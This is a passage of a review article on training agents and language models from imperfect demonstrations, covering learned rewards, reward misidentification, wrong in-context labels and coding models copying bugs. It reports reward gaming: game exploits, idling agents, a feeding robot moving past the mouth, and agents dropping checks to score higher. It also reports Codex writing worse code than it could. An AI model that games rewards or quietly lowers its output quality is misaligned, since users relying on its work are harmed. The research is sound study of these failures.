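$$\sum_t -\,m_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t)$$

If a demonstrator opens the wrong spreadsheet, closes it, and opens the right one, $m_t$ is 0 for the first action and 1 for the other two. The agent learns to close a wrong file when it sees one, but is never rewarded for opening one. Bu and colleagues used this approach on computer agents' own runs. They trained only on correct steps, taken from both successful and failed runs, and kept the earlier steps as context.

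This works only if the check recognizes the repair as a correct step, which a filter that looks for unusual behavior may fail to do. In one of Sojib and colleagues' recordings, the robot nudged a fallen coffee pod upright, and the deviation peaked sharply because such a nudge was rare in the data. It then declined as the demonstration returned to normal. They propose using this pattern to find recoveries, but Good-in-Bad doesn't yet do so. ReTVL gives corrections a high weight, although its success rates don't show how much of the gain came from keeping them rather than from giving mistakes less weight.

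Engineers can also construct examples of an agent recovering from a mistake. Wu and colleagues start from a successful recording and change the goal so that one of its steps becomes wrong. For example, if the recording shows someone opening last year's folder, the new goal might require this year's. A language model then writes the next step, in which the agent notices the error and goes back. On harder phone tasks, agents that practiced and then learned from their successful runs succeeded 15% of the time. Training on the constructed recoveries before practice raised this to 24%. Adding corrections of the agent's own errors during practice raised it to 35%, though that version also kept the good steps from failed runs, so finer filtering may explain part of the gain.

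Adding more recovery examples can hurt performance. Bu and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed and got the best results when 10% of the training steps involved noticing or repairing an error. At 30%, the success rate on OSWorld fell to 14.8%, below the rate with no such steps. They suggest that too many of these examples lead the agent to reflect in ways that don't help.

The benefit of training on repaired errors also depends on whose errors they are. Bu and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 steps from the OpenCUA recordings that didn't involve reflecting on an error, and it had a success rate of 15.3%. Replacing a tenth of these steps with ones in which people dealt with their own errors raised the rate to 16.1%, while using steps in which agents recovered from agents' errors raised it to 18.8%. A filter that discards human repairs may therefore do fairly little harm to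 a software agent's performance, because they mostly aren't the repairs it needs.

Bu and colleagues found that the errors in human recordings tend to be simple and immediately visible, such as a missed click, while agents often choose a wrong subgoal and discover it several steps later. These planning errors are harder to undo. The largest OpenCUA model they tested completed the task 45.5% of the time when it took over immediately after an error, but only 25.9% of the time when it took over after five more steps in the wrong direction. They also found that existing training data covers planning errors less well than simple ones, so even an unfiltered set of demonstrations may contain few examples of anyone correcting a planning error.

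## How can a learner outperform its demonstrators?

A filter can only keep behavior that somebody recorded. If everyone in the office submits claims through the long menu path, no selection of recordings will teach an agent to use the toolbar button. Averaging over demonstrators can outperform each of them by removing their scattered errors, as it did for the chess models, but it doesn't produce methods that none of them used. To find those, a learner needs a way to judge which methods are better, and it has to try things out.

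A learner could get that idea from an inferred reward, but the usual way of inferring one makes this difficult. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that inverse reinforcement learning typically looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal. If the office worker always takes the menu path, that reward will probably give points for opening menus, and an agent that optimizes it will open them too.

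Comparisons avoid this because they don't require the reward to make any claim look optimal. If someone judges that one claim went better than another, the reward only has to score it higher. This also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would score every recording the same.

### Learning from a ranking

Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX, starts with recordings ranked from worst to best. A neural network predicts a reward for each situation, and the total for a recording $\tau$ is the sum of these predictions, $\hat J(\tau)$. For each pair in which $\tau^+$ ranks above $\tau^-$, training minimizes

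$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat J(\tau^+)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau^+)} + e^{\hat J(\tau^-)}}$$

This is the noisy-rationality formula applied to a choice between two recordings. The penalty is small if the better recording has a clearly higher total. The method mostly compares short excerpts, so a dozen recordings can supply thousands of training pairs.

The agent then practices the task by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn more of the predicted reward. It can learn behavior that appears in none of the recordings. T-REX therefore relies on the assumptions that people can recognize better performances even when they can't produce good ones, and that whatever distinguishes the good recordings from the bad also distinguishes still better performances from the best recording.

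### Three expense claims

Suppose the office worker files three claims, in 40, 30 and 22 steps, and ranks the shorter ones higher. If the reward is $-w$ for every step, the totals differ by $10w$, $8w$ and $18w$ in the three comparisons. The three penalties add up to 2.08 if $w$ is zero, 0.84 if it is 0.1, and 4.44 if it is −0.1. Training lowers this sum, so it learns a negative reward for each step.

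With $w$ at 0.1, the recordings score −4.0, −3.0 and −2.2. Nobody has recorded a claim filed in 18 steps, but it would score −1.8, higher than any of the recordings, so the agent has a reason to look for a way to do it. If the toolbar button saves four clicks, the agent can use it to reach 18 steps.

However, all three recordings end with a submitted claim, so ranking them can't show that submitting matters. An agent that closed the form immediately would get the best score unless the engineer also required a submitted claim.

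The same gap can lead the agent to skip a required check. Suppose each recording includes the four-step check for double payment, and the reward includes a value $c$ for doing it. All three totals then include $c$, so it cancels out of every comparison. As a result, training does not push $c$ away from zero, and the agent can also reach 18 steps by dropping the check.

Suppose only the 40-step recording includes the check, because only that trip involved a shared hotel. The ranking is then evidence against the check. Setting $c$ to −1 lowers the combined penalty from 0.84 to 0.56, so the agent would avoid the check even if it took no time.

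If all three claims include the check, a fourth recording could fix this. Suppose she files a claim in 18 steps without the check and ranks it last. For its total of −1.8 to fall below the 40-step claim's, $c$ must exceed 2.2, so dropping the check to save four steps no longer raises the total. But to make this recording, she has to know which shortcut to warn against.

### A ranking made from noise

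Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and those of similar quality are hard to rank. D-REX, introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), generates a ranking automatically. It trains a clone on the demonstrations, then runs the clone with a growing share of its actions replaced by random ones. It ranks the runs with fewer random actions higher and passes the ranking to T-REX.

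The method assumes that the clone is better than random behavior and that more noise makes it worse. When Brown, Goo and Niekum checked this on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, average performance fell fairly steadily as they added noise.

However, D-REX's assumption that noisier runs are worse can hold for whole runs and still fail at a single step. Suppose the clone always saves to last year's folder by mistake. If the dialog offers two folders, the clone saves to last year's 75% of the time when half its actions are random, and 50% of the time when all of them are. The mistake is more common in the less noisy runs, which D-REX ranks higher, so the learned reward will tend to favor it. D-REX can correct flaws that noise makes worse, such as detours, but it is likely to treat a consistent mistake as part of the goal.

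### What happened in the video games

The demonstrators in the main experiments were partly trained programs. For T-REX, the researchers ranked the demonstrators' recordings by true score but hid the score from the reward network. The table compares the best demonstration's score with the learned policy's average score. The last column shows a policy that the D-REX researchers trained with a bonus for every moment it stayed alive.

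| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | Bonus for staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
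| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In 2019, T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. However, both papers report the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires the true score, which an office wouldn't have. The bonus for staying alive also beat the best demonstration in three games, so some of the improvement in those games may have come from learning to survive.

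Some of the high scores also came from odd behavior. In Q*bert, T-REX found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, for making an enemy jump off the edge, and D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX learned to reward long games over winning. Some D-REX agents sat at the start screen collecting tiny rewards for doing nothing. The researchers fixed this by adding recordings of inactivity and ranking them last, which is the same kind of fix as the fourth expense claim.

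T-REX had mixed results on simulated robots. With the weakest demonstrations, it made a running robot called HalfCheetah travel 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration and 199 for a program trained on the true reward. The robot still crawled as the demonstrator had, but faster. With a different robot and better demonstrations, T-REX reached only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 in the best demonstration.

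Brown and colleagues also tried recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games, but it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. In another test, paid workers ranked videos of the programs' games. Their choices matched the true order 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

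### When going further is justified

Brown, Goo and Niekum proved a condition that guarantees improvement over the demonstrators' average. If $J^*$ is the best possible true return and $J_{\text{demo}}$ the demonstrators' average, the learned policy does better than they did whenever

$$J^* - J_{\text{demo}} > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learned policy's behavior is from the best policy's in the features that the reward depends on.

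The demonstrators must thus fall far enough short of the best to outweigh the learner's errors. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so no total can exceed 100. With an error of 0.01 per situation, the demonstrators must fall more than 2 points short of the best, even if $\epsilon_\Phi$ is zero. With an error of 0.1, they must fall more than 20 points short. Extrapolating from a near-expert is therefore harder to justify than extrapolating from a beginner.

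The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires knowing the true reward. The hardest part to satisfy is $\epsilon_{\max}$, because it covers every situation, including ones that appear in no recording. A learner trying to outperform its demonstrators will probably end up in some of these unrecorded situations.

In theory, comparisons narrow the choice of rewards quickly. Under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison eliminates half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would eliminate 99%. But real comparisons aren't random samples of everything an agent could do. If three recordings all include the check, comparing them can't eliminate a reward that is wrong only in how it values the check.

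### Right about the comparisons, wrong about the goal

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested what happens in those unrecorded situations. They trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons between recordings for each of three simulated robot tasks, and used the true reward to decide which recording was better. The recordings came from a trained program with varying amounts of noise, so the data included good performances. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

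| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings show the spoon approaching the mouth from in front. The learned reward increased as the spoon moved in that direction and kept increasing past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement had happened to correlate slightly with high rewards, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

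*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion. Something similar could happen with the expense claims. If the 22-step claim was short because it listed only one receipt, the learned reward might favor listing fewer receipts, and the agent could raise its score by leaving receipts out.

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 277 under that reward, while the policy that reliably fed the patient averaged 124. Accuracy on new comparisons didn't reliably predict these failures. In one test, rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behavior than rewards with 98.5% accuracy.

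Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, helped a lot in the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant but the reward depended on it in the wrong way. So this kind of failure can occur even if an engineer removes every measurement unrelated to the goal.

### When the controls hold people back

Some demonstrators know what to do but can't show it with the controls they have. A joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time forces even an expert into slow, separate movements. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) assume that such a demonstrator reaches the right goal and does as well as the controls allow. The flaw is then in how she reaches it, and it disappears once the robot can move freely.

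The method ignores the demonstrator's actions and measures progress. It scores each situation by how few steps remained before a successful recording ended. If the score shrinks by 5% for each remaining step, a situation 20 steps from the end scores $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, and one 10 steps from the end scores about 0.60. The reward for a move is the increase in this score.

An older version of this idea trained the scores of unfamiliar situations toward zero, which made every shortcut look bad. Li and colleagues instead estimate those scores from the robot's own practice. If the robot leaves familiar situations with 20 steps to go and returns to them four moves later with 8 to go, the method scores the halfway point as if 14 steps remained. The robot can then learn that the unfamiliar route leads somewhere useful.

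On a grid, the demonstrator could move in only four directions and took 32 steps. The learner could also move diagonally and averaged 25.2 steps, close to the minimum of 24. None of the other methods beat the demonstrator. A real robot arm then learned to pick up a cube, using joystick demonstrations recorded in simulation. The conference abstract reports that it finished in 11 seconds, ten times faster than behavior cloning. The full paper gives 12 seconds for the arm and 100 for behavior cloning, which is closer to eight times faster.

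Penalizing every step is a simpler way to encourage speed, but if failure ends the task, it can teach an agent to fail quickly, for example by closing the expense form at once. In a maze, the older method with this penalty averaged 111 steps at best, compared with 101 for the new method.

The method needs a clear goal situation, and its measure of progress can mislead. *Event2Reward* (2026) warns that a reward based on elapsed time in successful recordings may keep rising while a task stalls or goes backward. The measure can also miss steps that leave no visible trace. After the office worker checks her colleague's spreadsheet and closes it, the form looks the same as before. If the score depends only on the form, the check adds no progress, so the agent has a reason to skip it. The robot test couldn't reveal this problem because picking up a cube involves no comparable step.

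### Demonstrations that were good enough

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard choices often settle for an acceptable result. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be satisfied that it didn't crash. On this view, a demonstration sets a minimum standard, which can change as the person gains experience or gets tired.

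The learner doesn't try to find out what the standard is. An engineer lists features that people would want to keep low, and the learner tries to beat each demonstration on all of them. For a performance $\xi$ and a demonstration $\tilde\xi$, it minimizes

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)) + 1\big)$$

where $f_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ and $\alpha_k$ sets the margin by which the learner has to win. If the sum is zero, the performance is at least as good as the demonstration however the person weighs the features, provided that she really does want less of each.

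Suppose the features are steps and unchecked items, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 for steps and 1 for items, and the demonstration has 30 steps and one unchecked item. An agent that takes 18 steps and leaves three items unchecked gets a penalty of 3, and taking fewer steps would not reduce it. An agent that takes 20 steps and checks everything gets zero. But if the engineer lists only steps as a feature, both agents get zero, because the method penalizes an agent only on the listed features.

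In a test of balancing a pole on a cart, T-REX scored 199, compared with 200 for the best methods, but it moved the cart around far more than the demonstrations did. It rarely beat a demonstration on every feature, so the demonstrator might well have rejected its performance. The new method beat a demonstration on every feature about 2.6 times as often as one randomly chosen demonstration beat another. That comparison favors the new method because it trains on those features.

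The test with human players of Lunar Lander is harder to interpret. The players averaged 173 points, and all the existing methods scored below zero. One version of the new method scored 193, but its other four versions scored between −487 and 6. The idea can clearly work on human recordings, but apparently not reliably.

### Corrected or misread?

An agent trained on the three expense claims can cut the best one from 22 steps to 18 either by using the toolbar button or by dropping the check for double payment. Using the button corrects the office worker's method, but dropping the check misreads her goal. Both versions score −1.8 under the inferred reward, so more training won't distinguish the correction from the misreading.

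A higher score on the learned reward doesn't show that the agent did the task well either. In Tien and colleagues' study, the policies scored best on the learned reward while failing the task. The researchers could detect the failure because each simulated task had a true reward. An expense claim has no true reward, so someone has to judge the steps the agent left out by something other than the inferred reward, such as the company's expense rules.

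## What do language models do with wrong answers in their examples?

Unlike an agent that knows only the office worker's recordings, a language model has other knowledge to judge them by, because its training text covered arithmetic, taxes and a great deal about expenses. People can give it a new task by putting a few worked examples in its prompt. These in-context examples don't change the model's weights, so the model has to combine them with what it learned in training.

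Suppose the office worker lists eight expenses, each marked "yes" or "no", and asks a model to mark a ninth. If most of the marks are consistent with "yes" meaning the company pays, but the taxi to the airport is marked "no", that one mark is probably a mistake and the model should ignore it. If all eight marks are reversed, with "no" beside the taxi and "yes" beside a cinema ticket, the column may instead show which expenses employees pay themselves, and the model should follow that pattern.

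### How many wrong labels are enough?

A reader can weigh the two possibilities with Bayes' rule. Suppose each mark, or label, has an independent 10% chance of being an error, whichever task she had in mind. If $r$ of the eight labels are reversed, the evidence for the ordinary task over the reversed one is

$$\frac{0.1^{\,r} \times 0.9^{\,8-r}}{0.9^{\,r} \times 0.1^{\,8-r}} = 9^{\,8-2r}$$

The last column of the table is for a reader who starts out giving the reversed task a chance of one in a million.

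| Reversed labels out of 8 | Evidence alone | After a prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 to 1 for the ordinary task | 6.6 billion to 1 for the ordinary task |
| 4 | Even | 1 million to 1 for the ordinary task |
| 6 | 6,561 to 1 for the reversed task | 152 to 1 for the ordinary task |
| 7 | 531,441 to 1 for the reversed task | 1.9 to 1 for the ordinary task |
| 8 | 43 million to 1 for the reversed task | 43 to 1 for the reversed task |

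The assumed error rate matters a lot. At 40% instead of 10%, eight reversed labels favor the reversed task by only about 26 to 1. The errors also have to be independent, and those in the folder habit weren't. If the office worker misread the column heading, she would reverse all eight labels by mistake, and more examples wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The calculation is a standard to compare models against, not a description of what they compute. Some theorists describe learning from in-context examples as Bayesian inference, but *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) cites later work that found this learning violates Bayesian consistency.

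### Random labels did little harm

At first, models seemed to hardly use the labels in their examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each run in two ways, on up to 26 datasets. The tasks included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions. Replacing the labels of the 16 examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

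The Bayesian reader wouldn't lose much either. Random labels in a two-label task reverse about half the examples, so the evidence roughly cancels. With 16 examples, at least 12 would have to be reversed to overcome a prior of one in a million, and random labels reverse that many about 4% of the time.

In a tougher test, every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% in classification, but in multiple choice it kept 97% of the improvement it had gained from correct examples. MetaICL, a smaller model with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of its improvement in classification and all of it in multiple choice.

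Swapping the examples' text for unrelated sentences lowered most of the tested models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. So the examples helped mainly by showing the models what kind of text and answers to expect, and the models did the task largely from prior knowledge.

However, some of the models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so wrong labels couldn't have lowered their accuracy much there.

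### Larger models followed reversed labels

The next year, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed labels consistently instead of randomizing them. They gave each model 16 examples per class and scored its answers against the ordinary labels. In a two-label task, a model that ignored the reversal would keep its usual accuracy, while one that followed it would fall below 50%.

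When the label on every example was reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the reversed label more than three-quarters of the time. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, and smaller models in other families changed little.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge appears as models get larger. Their evidence for this is a little weaker than it could be. They classed even the largest GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, as a small model because it behaved like the small ones. The three PaLM models are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in size.

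Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version of PaLM, never scored below chance, even when all the labels in its examples were reversed. Yet it was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at the smallest size. It could evidently learn a new mapping from examples, but followed one less readily when the labels already had a meaning.

If errors are independent, 32 reversed labels favor the reversed task by about 10³⁰ to 1 under the Bayesian standard, so the larger models' behavior seems reasonable. But if the office worker misread the column heading, a model that sticks to its prior knowledge will serve her better.

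### Where the wrong answer enters

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used the term "harmful imitation" for what Wei and colleagues counted as an ability. Halawi and colleagues worried partly that a model could reproduce a programmer's bugs along with her intentions. They studied how false examples change a model's answer from one layer of the network to the next.

They used 14 text-classification datasets and up to 40 examples. In the main test, they shifted every label consistently, so all sports articles might be labeled "business". To see how an answer developed, they took the network's partial result after each layer and converted it directly into an answer, skipping the remaining layers.

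In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were true or false. Past a certain depth, it kept rising with true examples and fell with false ones. For GPT-J, this split began between layers 13 and 14 on most datasets. With false examples, GPT-J scored 37.4% when it used all its layers and 47.7% when the researchers cut off everything after layer 16. With true examples, the same cut lowered its score only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

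In some cases the model may have had the right answer and then lost it, but the cut recovered only about 10 points of the 28-point drop that false examples had caused. In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, the gain was under one point and well within the margin of error.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the drop in accuracy caused by false examples to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Some heads in the later layers attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and made the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five of these heads reduced the gap between the model's accuracy with true examples and with false ones by an average of 38.9%, and hardly changed its accuracy with true examples.

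These results also help reconcile the earlier two. With 40 examples, GPT-J lost 28 points when the labels were consistently wrong but only 15 when they were random. Min and colleagues mostly tested random labels, used 16 examples and averaged over many tasks, which would all make the effect look smaller. When there were more than two possible labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the specific wrong label that fit the examples, so it was picking up their pattern and not just making random errors. GPT-J is far smaller than the largest GPT-3, which suggests that the tendency to follow false labels varies by degree across models and isn't limited to the largest ones.

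### Can small models reverse a label's meaning?

Krishna Kumar tested whether eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can follow reversed labels in their examples, and concluded that they can't. The main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero across all eight tasks. But this measure counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one. Those labels always differ, so even a model that followed the reversal perfectly would score zero.

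The ordinary accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives them for short movie reviews, where the only labels are positive and negative.

| Model | 8 correct examples | 1 reversed | 2 reversed | 4 reversed | 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
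| Mistral-7B | 91.8% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

In the reversed columns, the prompt contained no correct examples. With eight reversed examples, the base Llama model gave the reversed label only 62.6% of the time, but its accuracy was still falling as the number of examples grew, so eight may have been too few for a full reversal. Gemma-3-4B's answers barely changed. Instruction training seemed to make Llama less likely to follow the reversal, as it had with PaLM, since the base version followed it more closely in four of the five two-label tasks.

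With a prior of one in a million, the Bayesian reader would ignore four reversed examples and switch to the reversed task at eight. Most of these models instead shift gradually, and several end up near 50%. This could be the worst outcome for the office worker, because a model that gives each label half the time isn't doing either task.

### A consistent error becomes a rule

Some language models can learn a strange rule from examples when it builds on the normal answer, such as adding one to the correct sum. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3. All six answered 7 at least some of the time, and did so more often with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 followed the rule almost perfectly after eight examples. The answer that fit the rule never appeared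 among the earlier answers, so the models couldn't have copied it.

The Bayesian standard suggests one reason why this is easier than reversing labels. Suppose an answer has ten possible values, and 10% of answers are errors, spread evenly over the nine wrong values. If the demonstrator intends ordinary addition, an answer that is one too high appears one time in 90. Under the off-by-one rule, the same answer appears 90% of the time, so each such example favors the rule by 81 to 1. Four of these sums therefore provide as much evidence as eight reversed labels.

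Ye and colleagues traced how Gemma-2, with 9 billion parameters, picks up an error like 1 + 1 = 3 from its examples. At the equals sign in the example, the model's early layers prepare the ordinary answer, 2. When the next symbol is 3, a group of attention heads appears to detect the mismatch. At the new sum, a second group attends to the earlier answers and carries over the extra 1. Different heads in this group do this in different ways. For instance, one raises the score of the next number up, while another lowers the score of the ordinary answer. A third group seems to combine the results.

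To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of six heads in the second group with what those heads produce for ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to getting every ordinary sum right. Replacing six random heads made little difference. The same six heads also helped the model shift multiple-choice answers by one letter and decode a simple cipher. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit they found is incomplete and that they tested only artificial tasks built around shifts.

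An expense claim could easily contain an off-by-one error. Suppose the office worker counts both the day she arrived and the day she left, so she enters four hotel nights for a three-night stay. If she does this in every example, a model may well learn to add one to the number of nights. Adding one would be right if the form asked for days of travel, and the examples would look the same. Switching off the heads would restore the ordinary count in both cases, so it would fix her mistake in the first case but break the rule she intended in the second.

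Rules with exceptions were harder. In base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, 13 + 35 is 50 instead of 48, but 60 + 16 is 76, as in ordinary arithmetic. After 32 examples, Gemma-2 made an unnecessary adjustment in 7% of the sums that needed none, and it did not adjust every digit that needed it in more than 80% of the sums that did need adjusting. Similarly, the office worker checks for double payment only when she shared a hotel. A model might therefore miss her intended exception while copying an error she makes every time.

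### Flawed reasoning at four examples and at forty

Many prompts also include the steps that lead to each answer. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how models with 8 to 32 billion parameters respond when either the steps or the answers are wrong. The tasks were school math problems, questions about dates, and a yes-or-no puzzle about whether a coin still shows heads.

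For a problem about the cost of three taxi rides at $20 each, one version of the example correctly calculates 3 × 20 = 60 but then gives a random number as its answer. The other version still gives 60 as the answer but replaces the multiplication with division.

With four or five examples, neither wrong answers nor wrong steps made much difference. With forty, either one roughly halved accuracy on the math and date problems. In the coin puzzle, wrong answers hurt most, because reversing "yes" and "no" gives the model a simple rule to learn. Even an 8-billion-parameter model learned to reverse its answers, and Yang and colleagues point out that this contradicts the earlier claim about small models. Wrong steps hardly affected the coin puzzle, perhaps because the model could still match the questions with their correct answers.

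So a test with a handful of examples can hide the harm that flawed reasoning does. But the long prompts apparently contained only flawed examples, which is far worse than an ordinary set of demonstrations. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if, say, four out of forty were flawed.

Yang and colleagues also found in a case study that the model's word-by-word probabilities fluctuated more after flawed examples. They take this as a sign that the model had detected the errors. But unusual text tends to make a model's predictions less certain, so the fluctuation may be only weak evidence of that.

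### Correct examples can hurt too

Removing every wrong answer doesn't guarantee a good set of examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models trained to reason at length high-quality solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one such example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models sometimes treated the new problem as if it were the old one. In one case, a model applied the idea of splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with equal sums to a question about divisibility, where it was irrelevant. With expense claims, a model might copy the exchange rate from a correct claim for a different trip.

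The remedy was to have the model compare the two problems and write down which strategies carry over, then solve the new problem without seeing the old solution. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the competition from 34%, when it answered directly, to 48%.

The problem also appears in a much simpler task, judging whether movie reviews are positive or negative. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited example reviews to reverse their sentiment and updated the labels to match. For example, they changed "I can say" that a film is wonderful (positive) to "I can't say" that it is (negative). When all 32 examples were edited, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 100.0% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.9% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

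Neutral sentences such as "The sun rises in the east" hurt performance less, leaving the two models at 85.6% and 95.1%, so the edited reviews did more than disrupt the prompt. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to expect a reversal and applied it to reviews that didn't have one. In other words, if a model gives too little weight to "can't", a review that contains "wonderful" and is labeled "negative" looks just like one with a reversed label.

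The newest models did better. Among those released in 2026, the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models stayed above 99%, though the smallest Gemma-4 fell to 83.2%. Larger models didn't always score higher. Llama-2's 70-billion-parameter version fell to 87.6%, while its 13-billion-parameter version scored 97.3%.

Only Qiu and colleagues tested models from 2026, and none of their examples had a wrong label. The newest models in the wrong-label experiments are Gemma-3 models from 2025, with at most 12 billion parameters. The stability of the large 2026 models is encouraging, but it doesn't show how they would treat the office worker's mistakes. A model that is better at working out the task from examples might ignore her scattered slips more reliably but also follow her consistent errors more closely.

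## Do coding models copy the bugs they are shown?

In the experiments with wrong labels, researchers chose the examples, but a coding agent (a language model that can read and edit files and run programs) finds its own. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a mileage form to an expense system and make it consistent with the other forms. The agent reads the hotel and meal forms to see how the project does things. They all store dates in the same format, and none of them checks that the person opening a claim is the person who filed it.

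The date format is a convention that the new form should follow. The missing check could be a fault that lets employees read each other's claims, or deliberate, because another part of the system runs that check before any form opens. The forms look the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell which is true from the forms alone. It can also search the rest of the system and use what it learned about security in training.

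### Completing a program that starts badly

OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 model trained on public code, wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after good ones, and this gap was wider in larger models. The buggy examples still ran but contained ordinary mistakes, such as counting one item too many. Telling Codex to write correct code helped only a little.

Codex's developers considered whether it was misaligned or merely confused. They called a model misaligned if it gives an answer the user doesn't want even though it can produce the wanted answer and can tell which one that is. Codex wrote better code after good examples, which showed it had the first ability. For the second, the developers assumed that a little extra training would teach it to recognize an instruction to write correct code. They thought confusion was unlikely to explain much, because such bugs are common in public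 code and so the examples shouldn't have been unusual. The growing gap doesn't show which explanation is right, since larger models write better code after good examples and so their performance can drop more.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models the first part of a program and asked them to finish it. They defined a potential bug as a small change to the first part that makes a previously correct ending fail. They created most of these bugs by reversing an operation, such as turning a plus into a minus.

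Given a task description and correct opening lines, four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters wrote a working program 41% to 55% of the time. When one operation in those lines was reversed, they succeeded 0.5% to 3% of the time. They did better with the opening lines deleted and only the description left, succeeding 4% to 9% of the time. When the bugs came instead from people's rejected submissions to programming websites, the success rate fell from 24–38% with correct opening lines to 1–4%.

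These results show models failing to compensate for a bug more than copying it. In one example, a program should report whether a running balance ever drops below zero, but the altered version subtracts each amount instead of adding it. Given amounts of 1 and 2, the balance goes to −1 and then −3, so the usual ending wrongly reports a drop below zero. A model couldn't go back and change the minus sign. It could still finish the program correctly by checking whether the balance rises above zero, but that is an odd thing to write. When Dinh and colleagues added a separate program that repaired the finished code, success rose to between 23% and 25%, still about half the rate when the opening lines had no bug.

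### The same task beside good and bad code

Current agents can edit any line and test their work, so they don't have to build on a bug. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) tested whether agents still carry existing vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use, into the new code they write.

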